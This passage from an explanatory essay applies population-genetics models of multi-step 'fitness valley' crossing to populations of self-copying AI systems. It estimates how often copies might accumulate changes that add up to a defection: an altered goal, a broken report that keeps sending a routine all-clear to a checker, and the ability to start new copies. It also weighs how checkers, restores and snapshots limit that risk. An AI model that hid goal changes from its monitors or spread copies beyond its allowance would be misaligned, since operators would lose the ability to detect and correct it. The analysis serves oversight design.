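| 10,000 | The first four | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 1 million | The first three | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 5 million | The first two | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 20 million | The first one | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 50 million | None | 1.1 × 10⁸ |

The wait is only a quarter as long in a population five thousand times larger. With unseen steps, the wait in a small population is at most about (K − 1)/μ generations plus the short wait for the last change, so each further step adds at most 10⁸ generations rather than multiplying the wait. Schweinsberg's theorem has the same sequence of regimes, but its thresholds are somewhat lower because he counts the first copy with the full set of changes, whether or not it survives. At this rate, his thresholds are 10,000, 1 million, 10 million and 32 million copies.

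The required population is far smaller when the intermediates reduce fitness. By the threshold formula of Weissman and colleagues, with p₂ in place of s, five steps and a fitness disadvantage δ of 0.1 make copies with the first change more likely to tunnel than to reach fixation once the population exceeds about 650. Any population of AI copies of concern is larger than that, so the product of the ratios μ/δ applies in nearly every case where the steps reduce fitness.

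Once Nμ₀ exceeds one, the first step becomes routine and only the later ones still depend on a lucky lineage. For three unseen steps in a population of a billion copies, the average wait is about 700,000 generations, or 80 years at one generation an hour, which is more than fifty times the two-step wait. Larger populations make the remaining steps routine one by one. According to Schweinsberg, at a rate of 10⁻⁸, all three steps are routine above roughly 10¹² copies, and all the steps of a five-step change are routine above roughly 10²⁰.

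### The chance within a limited time

All the probabilities so far assume that lineages have as much time as they need. Lineages in many populations of AI copies will have less, for instance because the operator restores the copies at intervals, and the calculation for short periods is much simpler.

Take any one copy that exists after T generations and trace its ancestry back to the start. The ancestry is a chain of about T copy events. A particular change has occurred somewhere along the chain with a probability of about μT, provided this is small. If the intermediates are neutral and the changes are independent, all K of them have occurred with probability

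(μT)^K if they may come in any order, and (μT)^K/K! if they must come in one fixed order,

since K changes can come in K! orders and only one of these counts. (K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1, so it is 6 for three changes and 120 for five.) Multiplying by N gives the average number of copies in the population that have the full set, and multiplying by s as well gives an upper limit on the chance of a lasting defector. For two steps in a fixed order this is Nμ²sT²/2, the bound already derived for that case.

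Schweinsberg traces the formula to a model of cancer that Armitage and Doll published in 1954 to explain why incidence rises as a power of age. He also proves when it gives the true waiting time and not just an average. In a population well above μ^(−K/2) copies, the chance that no copy has the full set by generation T is exp(−N(μT)^K/K!). Populations that large produce the first full set in fewer than 1/√μ generations (10,000 in the example), too soon for any lineage to grow large. Over longer spans in smaller populations, a few lineages grow large by chance and produce full sets in clusters. The formula then still gives the right average number of copies with the full set, but the chance that any copy has it is lower than the formula gives.

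With μ = 10⁻⁸ and T = 1,000, μT is one in 100,000. If the changes must occur in a fixed order, the chance that one ancestry contains two steps is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, falling to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ for three and 8 × 10⁻²⁸ for five. Unseen steps therefore protect very well on this timescale, as each one divides the chance by 100,000 or more. In a billion copies, the chance that a lasting three-step defector arises within a thousand generations is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing the thousand generations by the average wait of 700,000 would give about 0.14 per cent, roughly 80,000 times too high.

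A time limit works much like a selective disadvantage. A lineage with a disadvantage of δ rarely lasts beyond 1/δ generations, and a lineage with a time limit of T generations never lasts beyond T. A limit of 1,000 generations therefore protects about as well per step as a checker that removes an extra one in a thousand intermediates each generation, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise an intermediate.

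### Changes that can come in several orders

Most defections would probably not need their changes to occur in one fixed order. Weissman and colleagues account for the other possible orders by changing the rates in their formulas. A copy with none of the K changes can acquire any of them first, so μ₀ becomes Kμ, μ₁ becomes (K − 1)μ, and so on down to μ for the last change.

If all the intermediates are selected against, the rate of defection rises by a factor of K!, as though each order were a separate route. If they are neutral, it rises by a factor of K · (K − 1)^(1/2) · (K − 2)^(1/4) · …, which is never more than K(K − 1). For five steps, the factor is 120 when intermediates are selected against and about 14 when they are neutral. For ten steps, it is 3.6 million and about 78. The neutral factor is smaller because, as with alternative second changes in the two-step case, extra ways forward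 from a neutral intermediate multiply the rate by only the square root of their number, and at later stages by the fourth root, the eighth root and so on.

*The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* compares a fixed order with any order when every change reaches fixation in turn, and the gain from allowing any order is also modest. With neutral intermediates, a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and a million individuals, three changes take 20 billion generations in a fixed order and 8.3 billion in any order. Ten changes take 90 billion and 19 billion. Ten changes can come in 3.6 million orders, but the wait shrinks less than fivefold because the population must still go through nine fixations in turn, with the options falling from ten for the first change to two for the ninth.

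The same paper calculates how much less fit than the starting type the intermediates can be before changes that can happen in any order lose their speed advantage over a single neutral path. In large populations, this limit is inversely proportional to the population size N for a given number of changes. Solving the paper's equation gives about 2.5/N for three changes and about 6/N for ten. With ten million copies, the 3.6 million possible orders of ten changes therefore make up for a fitness disadvantage of only about six in ten million. In a population of 100 with intermediates 5 per cent less fit than the starting type, the wait when changes can happen in any order gets shorter as the number of required changes rises to 31, then gets longer. This never happens when the order is fixed. The wait shortens because leaving the starting type is the slow step, and requiring more changes gives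 more ways to leave it.

The K! orders also need not be equally good. The best-known biological count comes from an antibiotic-resistance gene, where five mutations together raise resistance to one drug about 100,000-fold. According to *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes*, only 18 of the 120 orders raise resistance at every step, or 27 paths if mutations can also be reversed. Each remaining order has at least one step that brings no gain, which a population would have to get past by tunneling or drift.

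The order of the steps could matter as much in the three-step example of an AI defection. Suppose the checker removes one in ten copies with a changed goal each generation, but only while their reporting still works, and no other intermediate is at a disadvantage. If the goal changes first, p₁ is about 3 × 10⁻¹². If the reporting breaks first, p₁ is about 8 × 10⁻⁷, because the copy keeps sending a routine all-clear that hides its later change of goal. If the ability to start copies comes first, the reporting can break next, and p₁ is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The three starting points together give about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ without a checker.

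So the checker removes about two fifths of the risk. A calculation that considered only the case where the goal changes first would put the chance about 400,000 times too low. The example is invented and assumes that a broken report is entirely harmless until the goal changes. An operator could largely close this gap by regularly feeding the checker deliberate faults to see whether copies reported them, because copies with a broken report would then be at a disadvantage.

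### Many possible routes

Several sets of changes may also each be enough to complete a defection. Weissman and colleagues find that the rates of these routes add up if the routes share no intermediate, or if they split at an intermediate that is harmful to fitness. If they split at a neutral intermediate, the overall rate again grows only with the square root of the number of routes.

Their general case is a tree in which every type has M possible next steps, each with rate μ, and K steps lead to a defector. The branching raises the rate of defection by a factor of M^K if selection acts against the intermediate types, and by M^(2 − 1/2^(K−1)), which never exceeds M², if they are neutral. If M is 100 and K is 5, these factors are ten billion and about 7,500. Not knowing the number of routes therefore adds the most error to estimates that rely on selection against the intermediates. Each step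 that selection acts against multiplies the rate by Mμ/δ, not μ/δ, so if a hundred different changes would each do for the next step, the factor of one in ten million becomes one in a hundred thousand.

Nobody knows M for organisms, as Weissman and colleagues stress, or for AI systems. They point out that there are vastly more possible pairs of mutations than single mutations, so a population might find a useful pair sooner than a useful single mutation, and they cite work on a surface protein of influenza A as an apparent case. The same reasoning applies to defection. Each longer route is less likely, but there are more long routes than short ones, and when the intermediates are neutral, each extra step lowers the chance so little that the greater number of routes could outweigh it.

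The number of possible orders, K!, eventually grows faster than the protection from harmful steps, which increases by a fixed ratio with each step. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* points out that, in its formula, the wait therefore begins to shrink beyond a certain number of steps, which is about δ/μ, or ten million, in the example. The paper argues that a valley this wide cannot exist, because if ten million separate changes were each harmful, nearly every new copy would have at least one and the starting type could not maintain itself.

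### Width counts for more than height

*Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* describes the obstacle as a barrier whose width is the number of changes needed to cross it and whose height is the starting type's fitness advantage over the intermediates. Its simulated individuals were strings of seven or ten binary digits, usually in populations of 250. One string was the peak, another several digits away was the way out, and all the others had the same low fitness. Each run stopped when an individual first found the way out, and each data point averages 250 runs. Crossing times ranged from ten to a million generations. The theory matched them well as long as the peak's advantage was large enough to keep the population clustered around it.

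In the notation used here, the approximate formula for the wait is

(1/(K! N μ)) · (δ/μ)^(K−1),

which is what the costly formula of Weissman and colleagues gives when the changes can come in any order and s drops out. The paper derives it by pretending that lineages in the valley never branch, and the simulations needed a small correction on top. The height enters as a power, and the width sets the power. Doubling the cost in a three-step defection, from 0.1 to 0.2, makes the wait four times longer. Adding a fourth step with a cost of 0.1 makes it about 2.5 million times longer.

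A population can easily enter a valley, however deep, because one bad copy event is enough. But the altered lineage is unlikely to survive there, in competition with unaltered copies, until the next change arrives, and each further step requires it to survive that wait again. The paper concludes that a population surrounded by valleys will most likely leave by the narrowest one, not the shallowest. In physics, by contrast, the height of an energy barrier matters most, because a particle needs a large and unlikely push to climb it but can then easily cross a long flat top.

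The conclusion holds among valleys whose selective disadvantages are all large enough to matter. If there is also a route with no disadvantage, the paper finds that the population usually takes it, even if it is longer. In the table of p₁, for example, five neutral steps have a chance of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, three times that of two steps with a disadvantage of 0.1. In a population of fifty million copies left alone for hundreds of millions of generations, the five-step route would therefore usually come first. Within a thousand generations, however, the five-step lineages have had no time to drift, and the two-step route is more than a million billion times likelier.

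## Simulations with rival mutations and changing population sizes

The formulas so far leave out rival improvements, changes in the number of copies, bursts of mutation and differences between otherwise identical copies. Biologists have included each of these in models and simulations, and these additions sometimes greatly change how long the full set of changes takes to arise.

### Rival one-step improvements

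A population of AI copies can also acquire beneficial changes that have nothing to do with defection. For instance, one change might make copies finish their work faster, so that the scheduler copies them more often while their goal stays the same. Such a change can take over the population before a two-step change has time to form. Ochs and Desai (2015) modelled this situation in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*. In their model, a population can either acquire a single mutation that is immediately beneficial or pass through a neutral or harmful intermediate to a double mutant with a larger advantage. Carrying both adaptations is strongly harmful, so only one can take over. For each set of parameter values, they simulated 1,000 populations and counted how often the double mutant took over.

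The double mutant won least often in populations of intermediate size. In one set of simulations, the rival, a useful single mutation, arose at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each step of the longer route had a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the intermediate was neutral and the double mutant had an advantage of 0.07. With a rival advantage of 0.05, the paper's formulas give the double mutant an 81 per cent chance of winning in a population of ten, 49 per cent at a hundred and 29 per cent at 250. The chance is lowest at roughly ten thousand and passes 99 per cent at a million. In a tiny population, drift carries the neutral intermediate to fixation almost as easily as the rival. As the population grows, selection favours the rival more reliably, while the intermediate's chance of fixation falls as 1/N. The longer route becomes likely again only when the population is large enough to produce successful double mutants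 while the rival is still spreading.

A rival's rapid takeover, which geneticists call a sweep, gives an intermediate lineage less time to acquire the second change. The sweep replaces the unaltered copies that would have produced new intermediates, and it leaves existing intermediates competing with fitter neighbours. For example, an intermediate might start with a fitness disadvantage of 0.01, while a double mutant has an advantage of 0.1 and a rival has an advantage of 0.05. By the end of the sweep, the intermediate's disadvantage has risen to 0.06 and the double mutant's advantage has halved. If the second change occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁸, the chance that one intermediate produces a successful double mutant drops from about 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁹, and soon afterwards no intermediates remain.

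For very large populations, Ochs and Desai found a compact result. The chance that the double mutant wins is

1 − exp(−2NΓ),

where Γ combines the mutation rates, the advantages and the time the sweep takes, and is roughly proportional to μ². With all rates at 10⁻⁸ and the advantages just given, a billion copies would take the two-step route about once in 1,100 races if the intermediate is neutral, and once in 2,300 if its cost is 0.01. The cost makes little difference because the sweep cuts off the long-lived lineages on which neutral tunneling depends. Even odds require about 770 billion copies with a neutral intermediate and 1.6 trillion with a cost of 0.01.

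The rival could also be an easier defection that needs fewer changes. If each route needs one more change first, with a rate of 10⁻⁸ and a cost of 0.01, the formula of Ochs and Desai gives two-step and three-step defections equal odds of coming first at about 10¹⁸ copies. In smaller populations, the two-step defection usually comes first.

They assume that the two adaptations exclude each other, which is a strong assumption for AI copies. A copy that works faster could still acquire a changed goal and a broken report, so a harmless sweep would only delay the defection. The sweep would act like an unplanned restore, except that the new population descends from a running copy rather than the trusted original. Suppose a billion copies undergo one such sweep every thousand generations. With neutral intermediates, the average wait for a two-step defection rises from 13,000 generations to about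 200,000. If the intermediates have a fitness disadvantage of 0.01, the wait hardly changes, because their lineages rarely last more than a few hundred generations.

A sweep can also help a defection if the improvement arises in a copy that already has the first change. All the descendants then carry both, and the first change reaches fixation. If the first change lowers fitness by 0.01, about one copy in a million has only that change at any time, so about one sweep in a million would carry it to fixation. At one sweep per thousand generations, this would happen once in a billion generations, while tunneling among a billion copies takes about a million generations. An operator would also have a good chance of noticing, since every copy examined after the sweep would have the changed goal.

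Sweeps slow a defection only while one-step improvements are still available. Servajean and Bitbol (2022), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, studied how populations reach their first peak, where no single change helps any more. They left out tunneling and assumed that each mutation spreads or dies out before the next appears. Larger populations reached a peak in fewer generations because they produced more mutations in each, but the peak was not always higher. Among randomly generated landscapes with three sites and more than one peak, the height of the first peak rose steadily with population size in only about 40 per cent of cases. In about 30 per cent, some finite size did best. A very large population of AI copies would therefore tend to use up its one-step improvements early. A two-step defection would then have no rivals until new tasks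 or a new scheduler made more one-step improvements possible.

### Populations that vary in size

In most models of tunneling, each death is matched by one birth, so the population size N stays fixed. In *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition*, Bovier, Coquille and Smadi (2018) let individuals give birth and die independently, with more deaths when the population is crowded. The population then fluctuates around the number its environment can sustain, which replaces N. They proved that three outcomes are possible, depending on how rare mutations are.

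If Nμᴷ is above one, copies with all K changes appear almost immediately, and the wait is mainly the time they take to spread, about K × ln(1/μ)/s generations. For two steps at the usual rates, this is about 370 generations, or 15 days at one generation an hour. If Nμᴷ is well below one, the wait is exponentially distributed and proportional to 1/(Nμᴷ). Each intermediate stage contributes the same factor, μ/δ, as in the fixed-size theory, so ordinary fluctuations in population size don't change the results for costly intermediates.

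In the third outcome, mutations are so rare that the population dies out by chance before any defector appears. This matters only for small populations. By a formula that Bovier and colleagues use, a population that settles at a thousand individuals, with members that reproduce twice as fast as they die when uncrowded, lasts about 10¹³¹ lifetimes. Somebody will shut down a population of AI copies long before it could die out by chance.

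They also considered a fit newcomer that has an advantage while rare but cannot drive out the original type, so the two settle into stable proportions. A defector that spread onto idle machines might behave this way. The operator would still have most of the unaltered copies and could easily think the defector was contained.

### Rapid growth, decline and fresh starts

Each change can take over the population before the next one arises only if other lineages die out. If no copies shut down and all multiply equally fast, the lineage of a copy that changes when the population is a thousand stays at about a thousandth of the population, however large it grows.

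In an extreme case, one original copy becomes a billion in 30 generations because every copy makes one new copy per generation and none shuts down. Each copy event alters only the new copy, so an average final copy is 15 copy events removed from the original. If each change occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per copy event, about 160 of the billion copies will have the first change on average, and the expected number with two changes in a fixed order is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. A population that stayed at a billion would reach the same expected number in about 15 generations. A thousand copies running for a million generations also make a billion copy events, but the expected number with both changes at the end is 0.05, about four thousand times higher. The expected number therefore depends on the length of the chains of copies as well as the total number of copy events, and rapid growth keeps the chains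 short.

Checking has much less effect while a population is growing than when its size is constant, because a lineage of intermediates with a slight disadvantage still grows in a doubling population, only a little more slowly. After 30 doublings, removing an extra one in a hundred intermediates each generation would leave 87 per cent of the intermediates that would otherwise exist, and removing one in ten would leave about a third. At constant size, the one-in-a-hundred rate makes a two-step defection among ten million copies about three hundred times slower. An operator who grew a population quickly would get little protection from the checker until growth stopped, and by then the population would already contain a stock of intermediates.

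These figures are for independent copies, as in a branching process, where each individual multiplies or dies without affecting the others. Bovier and colleagues describe research that uses these models for shrinking populations, like tumour cells under chemotherapy, which die out unless they produce a resistant variant in time. They object that the models leave out competition and let any surviving population grow forever.

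The same method gives the risk while an operator phases out a population that is still copying itself. If a population of a billion copies shrinks by 10 per cent per generation, there will be about ten billion more copy events. These will produce about a hundred copies with the first change, and the expected number of copies with both changes is about 10⁻⁵. A copy with both would spread only if it multiplied faster than the operator removed it. If copying stops when the phase-out begins, the risk from further copying errors is zero.

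A population can also pass repeatedly through very small numbers. Cárdenas, Corredor and Santos-Vega (2022), in *Genomic epidemiological models describe pathogen evolution across fitness valleys*, simulated germs spreading among 1,000 hosts. Eight changes separated the original type from a drug-resistant one, and every type in between competed poorly. When infection spread easily, mutants nearly always shared a host with the original type, which outcompeted them, and drug treatment cleared the infection completely. When infection spread slowly, some hosts carried only mutants, which could keep changing without that competition. Resistant germs had time to evolve, and the drug was only half as effective. Slow spread helped resistance evolve only when many changes were needed and the types in between competed very poorly, and very slow spread let the infection die out. When few changes were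 needed, fast spread worked better because it produced more mutants.

The nearest equivalent for AI copies is a new server cluster that an operator fills with descendants of one running copy. If that copy is an intermediate, its descendants have no unaltered competitors there, so working slightly worse no longer counts against them and the risk of detection is their only remaining disadvantage. With one intermediate per million copies, this would happen in about one in a million new clusters. Operators could prevent it by starting each cluster from the trusted original.

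### Changes that arrive in bursts

In the simulations in *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers*, when a population had 50 cells and the intermediates had half the normal fitness, bursts of mutation produced 3.55 times as many two-step adaptations as a steady mutation rate with the same average. When the intermediates had a 1 per cent advantage, bursts produced only 1.15 times as many.

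The effect of concentrating mutations in bursts grows quickly with the number of steps. If all mutations occur during one fiftieth of the time, at fifty times the average rate, the first change occurs as often as before, but always during a burst, when each later change is fifty times more likely. For rare mutations and disadvantaged intermediates, the increase is therefore about 50-fold for two steps and 2,500-fold for three. A calculation in the same paper for intermediates with a disadvantage of about 2 per cent gives 49 and 2,441. The full increase requires bursts that outlast the successful intermediate lineages, which last about fifty generations at that disadvantage. If the intermediates are neutral, the chance of success depends on the square root of the mutation rate, so the two-step increase is at most about sevenfold.

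The results were qualitatively the same in expanding populations. A burst might be a period of storage faults or of copies rewriting many of their own stored notes. The average rate over a year would then greatly underestimate the risk of a harmful multi-step defection, and a checker that worked at the same pace all year would do most of its checks outside the bursts. A restore soon after each burst would remove the altered lineages it started.

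### Identical copies that perform differently

Copies with identical code can also differ in how often they get copied. One may run on a faster machine, and its new copies may start on the same machine. Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018), in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, simulated a comparable effect in genetically identical cells that divide at different speeds. At every division a cell received a small random change in fitness, typically about 1 per cent up or down, which its descendants kept for a set number of divisions. The population had 100 cells, the intermediate had a fitness disadvantage of 0.05, and each simulation ran for 3,650 generations.

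Random fitness differences that lasted up to about ten generations did not change the rate of valley crossing. Differences that lasted longer made crossing faster, because an intermediate that arose in an unusually fit cell kept that cell's advantage long enough to take over. If selection is ignored, ten such differences add up to a spread of about 3 per cent, which is smaller than the intermediate's fitness disadvantage, and a hundred add up to about 10 per cent, which is larger. In a variant in which each difference had a fixed chance of disappearing at every division, an average lifetime of just over three generations was enough to speed up crossing, probably because a few differences lasted much longer than average.

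The effect was strongest in populations of intermediate size. Van Egeren and colleagues found that with thousands of cells or more, tunneling was always the fastest route, so a company with billions of interchangeable copies should see little difference. The effect could matter more in isolated groups of about a hundred copies, where fast machines could mask an altered lineage's disadvantage for as long as the lineage stayed on them.

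### When the full set of changes does not win

All these models give the complete combination an advantage over every other type. Ashcroft, Michor and Galla (2014), in *Stochastic tunneling and metastable states during the somatic evolution of cancer*, also studied cases where it has no such advantage. They found that if cells with both mutations are the fittest type, the time to takeover grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N. If another type is fitter, the population can settle into a long-lasting mixture, in which new mutations replace the mutated cells that selection removes and the proportions stay nearly constant. Cells with both mutations still take over eventually, because the model has no reverse mutations, but only after a rare series of chance events has eliminated every fitter type.

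The wait for a less fit type to take over by chance grows exponentially with population size. In one simulation of 300 cells, the original type had a fitness of 1, the intermediates 0.96 and the double mutants 0.91, and both mutation rates were 1 per cent. The original type disappeared after about 28,000 generations and the intermediates after about 45,000. Ashcroft and colleagues derived a formula for the case in which the intermediate is the fittest type. If the intermediate has an advantage of 0.05 and the second mutation has a rate of 2 per cent, the formula gives a wait of about 600 generations for 200 cells, 1.3 million for 1,000 and 40 billion for 2,000.

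For AI copies, this means that a checker that removes complete defectors faster than they multiply has a far greater effect than one that removes only intermediates. Suppose that complete defectors, which have both changes, multiply 10 per cent faster than the rest, but the checker removes an extra 11 per cent of them each generation. Their net disadvantage is then 0.01, so their lineages cannot spread and the combination no longer counts as a defection. If intermediates also have a disadvantage of 0.01, a population of a billion contains on average a thousandth of a copy with both changes, and a population of a trillion contains about one. Takeover would take longer than any practical period. Such copies could still do harm before the checker removed them, and in a large enough population some would always be present.

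If the removal rate falls from 11 per cent to 9, the same copies have a net advantage of 0.01. A lasting defection then arises among a billion copies about once every ten million generations, which is roughly a thousand years at one generation an hour. For a trillion copies, the same formula gives about one a year.

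## Tests in microbes, digital organisms, malaria parasites and tumours

Modellers set the number of steps, their rates and their fitness penalties before a simulation starts, but researchers studying a real population have to work these out, usually after the full combination of changes has appeared. One of the most closely traced cases is a bacterium that evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

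### Citrate use in Lenski's bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh medium, where it goes through about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample, which researchers can revive later. The medium contains a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate. *E. coli* can break citrate down but cannot take it into the cell while oxygen is present.

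Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one population had evolved the ability to use citrate by generation 31,500. Citrate users outnumbered the other cells soon after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. Thirty years into the experiment, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, reported that it was still the only one of the twelve populations with this ability.

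Each population had gone through billions of mutations by then, far more than the number of possible single-letter changes in the genome. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, concludes that every ordinary one-step change had occurred many times in each. The remaining explanations were that citrate use needed one extremely rare mutation, or that it needed an ordinary mutation that works only in cells with certain earlier changes.

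Blount tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen cells of different ages. If one rare mutation were enough, the ancestor should produce citrate users about as often as later cells do. He found none among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones (strains each grown from one cell) from the first 15,000 generations. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) report in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* that 270 clones yielded 17 citrate-using mutants across all the replays. These mutants came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later.

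The ancestor's rate of mutation to citrate use is therefore below 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. This limit is three divided by the number of ancestral cells tested, so the true rate could be far lower.

Sequencing the genomes of 29 clones showed that the population had split into three main branches, which coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before any cell could use citrate. Blount and colleagues found that 8 of the 37 clones they tested from the third branch gave rise to citrate users, compared with 2 of 55 from the first and 2 of 97 from the second. From this they infer at least two enabling mutations, one that arose before the branches separated and another within the third. The route therefore had at least three steps, including the final change that let cells take up citrate.

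The last step was a duplication of 2,933 letters of DNA, which placed the gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present. Blount and colleagues put many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor and into cells from all three branches. Cells from the third branch grew quickly and consistently on citrate, while the others grew slowly and erratically. The earlier mutations therefore made the last one work better. Blount and colleagues could not rule out that some earlier mutation also made such rearrangements more frequent.

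In the replays, the last step happened through many different mutations. Of the 19 re-evolved citrate users, eight had duplications like the original, though no two had the same boundaries. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA had landed beside the transporter gene and switched it on. The rest had other rearrangements, and all 19 mutations affected the same gene. An estimate based only on the duplication in the original line, which began in 1988, would have missed all the others. This shows the problem of alternative second changes in a real organism.

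This case fits one part of the definition of tunneling but perhaps not another. The final change arose in the third branch before that branch had taken over the population. But there may not have been a valley, because one early enabling mutation, in the gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell, was useful by itself. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that it helped cells grow on acetate and later helped save the first, weak citrate users from extinction. A step that brings its own advantage does not count towards K, so the citrate case provides no measurement of how long a population needs to cross a valley of known depth. It is better evidence that earlier, unnoticed mutations can prepare a population for a change.

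Those mutations produced no trait researchers could screen for. Blount and colleagues could identify the prepared clones only by letting them evolve again and waiting for the outcome. Even then, 4 of the 12 prepared clones they could place on the family tree came from branches that never produced a citrate user in the original experiment.

One success in twelve populations also gives only a rough idea of the rate. It is statistically consistent with an average of anywhere from one success in forty such experiments to five or six in each. Leon and colleagues argue that the innovation depended on the population keeping the potential to evolve it until competition subsided. This fits Ochs and Desai's finding that rival one-step improvements can crowd out a longer route.

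Other researchers doubt that the ability to use citrate is so hard to reach. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported in 2016 that they had isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants by selecting for them directly, some after as few as 12 generations. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) returns to the question of how much the outcome depended on the population's history. The difference in conditions may explain much of the disagreement. When Blount and colleagues built the first version of the trait into a prepared clone, the cells did not begin to grow on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, but in Lenski's experiment the next transfer comes after 24 hours. The trait gave them an advantage of only about 1 per cent. In a culture with little else to eat and no daily transfer, the same weak ability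 can determine which cells multiply. Conditions can therefore change K and s as much as the genes do, and an operator who altered a scheduler's rules for picking copies could shorten a route to defection without changing the copies themselves.

In January 2003 one of the experiment's flasks turned unusually cloudy, and the laboratory ended that population because every earlier case of cloudiness had been contamination. In March it restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Twenty days later, or about 130 generations, the flask was cloudy again. The laboratory had unknowingly restored citrate users that were already in the frozen sample. Restoring AI copies from a recent snapshot would carry the same risk, and only a snapshot from before the first change would be safe.

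### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a computer system in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. Researchers can repeat an Avida experiment many times and record every mutation. Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami used it in 2003 to study a logic function that takes at least 19 instructions to perform. They gave programs extra processor time for simpler functions too, and 23 of 50 populations evolved the complex one. They also ran 50 populations in which only the complex function earned extra time, and none evolved it.

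The second result is most relevant to a defection whose individual steps bring no advantage. When no intermediate step was rewarded, the need for many coordinated instructions kept all 50 populations from evolving the complex function during the experiment, but it stopped only about half of them when simpler functions were rewarded.

Some of the mutations that led to the complex function were harmful when they arose. In one population, a strongly harmful mutation came directly before the one that produced the function, and undoing it in the successful program destroyed the function. This could have been an isolated accident. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested whether such mutations matter over the long run by comparing ordinary populations with others in which the software allowed no harmful mutations.

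The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness. Covert and colleagues found that some harmful mutations had served as stepping stones across fitness valleys that the populations could not otherwise have crossed. This experiment is stronger than nearly all the evidence from nature because it removes the suspected cause and measures the difference. The restriction resembles a perfect checker that stops every disadvantaged intermediate before it can copy itself. It would not stop neutral intermediates. The restriction also deprived the populations of useful adaptations, so an operator using such a checker would probably see slower improvement.

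*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* criticises Avida's default settings as unlike anything in nature. Under these settings, a rewarded function raises fitness by 100 to 3,100 per cent, and average fitness rises about 20-million-fold in 10,000 generations, about seven orders of magnitude more than in experiments with living organisms. When the rewards were closer to natural ones, chance mostly determined the fate of mutations that changed fitness by about 20 per cent or less, and selection did not act on those below about 7.5 to 10 per cent.

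This criticism is a good reason not to estimate biological waiting times from Avida. It matters less for AI copies, since a defector's advantage could be as large as the rewards in Avida. It applies more strongly to the first experiment of 2003, in which large rewards for simple functions brought the populations most of the way to the complex one.

### Chloroquine and malaria

Chloroquine was the standard malaria drug for decades. The parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* becomes resistant to it mainly through changes in one gene, *pfcrt*, whose protein can then carry the drug away from where it acts. Resistance to another drug, atovaquone, can come from a single change in a different gene. The two drugs therefore allow a rough comparison between resistance that needs one change and resistance that needs more than one.

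In a 2004 review of drug resistance, the malaria researcher Nicholas White estimated that chloroquine resistance arises about once in 10²⁰ parasites. The usual figure for atovaquone resistance is about once in 10¹², roughly the number of parasites in one very sick patient. On these figures, chloroquine resistance arises a hundred million times less often.

The chloroquine and atovaquone estimates are hard to compare directly. The chloroquine estimate rests on fewer than ten known origins in about fifty years and on rough guesses at how many parasites lived in that time. It counts only resistant strains that spread far enough for someone to identify them, whereas the atovaquone estimate comes from treatment failures in individual patients and so includes resistant parasites that never reached anybody else. Many chloroquine-resistant parasites may have arisen and died with their host, which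 would explain part of the gap between the estimates.

In 2014, Summers, Martin and colleagues made more than 100 versions of the *pfcrt* protein, placed them in the membranes of frog eggs and measured how much chloroquine each one transported. Resistant parasites in nature carry between four and ten changes in this protein. In the frog eggs, two changes were enough for weak transport and four for full activity. Evolution could take several routes, but each had a strict order, and changes added in the wrong order reduced transport. By this measure K is two, because every change after the second can itself increase transport. However, the study measured only chloroquine transport, and a parasite in a patient must also survive any other effects of the changes.

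The biochemist Michael Behe had already made chloroquine central to his case for intelligent design. In *The Edge of Evolution* (2007) he treated one in 10²⁰ as a measure of how rarely evolution finds a combination whose parts are useless alone. Humans are far less numerous than parasites, so he put the wait for a comparable combination in our own lineage at about 10¹⁵ years. (A million people with ten-year generations would need that long to produce 10²⁰ births.)

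Durrett and Schmidt responded in *Genetics* in 2008. Their model of two successive mutations, the first of them neutral, gave a wait of 216 million years, about five million times shorter than Behe's. Behe replied in the same journal that his number came from observations of parasites, and that a model that gave a different number was probably leaving something out. Durrett and Schmidt stood by their criticism of his argument.

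Behe was right that resistance appears to require at least two changes, and the frog-egg experiments later confirmed this for transport of the drug. He was also right that a model with a neutral first change may be too optimistic. But his calculation fails because the chance per birth of completing a combination can differ between species. It depends on how much the intermediate reduces fitness and, in populations too small for tunneling, on population size.

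The estimated rate of chloroquine resistance is also suspiciously low if resistance requires only two mutations. Published mutation rates for the parasite are about 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ per letter of DNA per replication, so two particular letters would change in the same replication about once in 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ parasites. Routes through a living intermediate can only raise the expected rate. The observed rate of one in 10²⁰ is therefore at or below the minimum expected rate. Something other than the two changes probably also holds resistance back, such as the difficulty a single resistant parasite has in surviving, multiplying in its host and reaching a mosquito.

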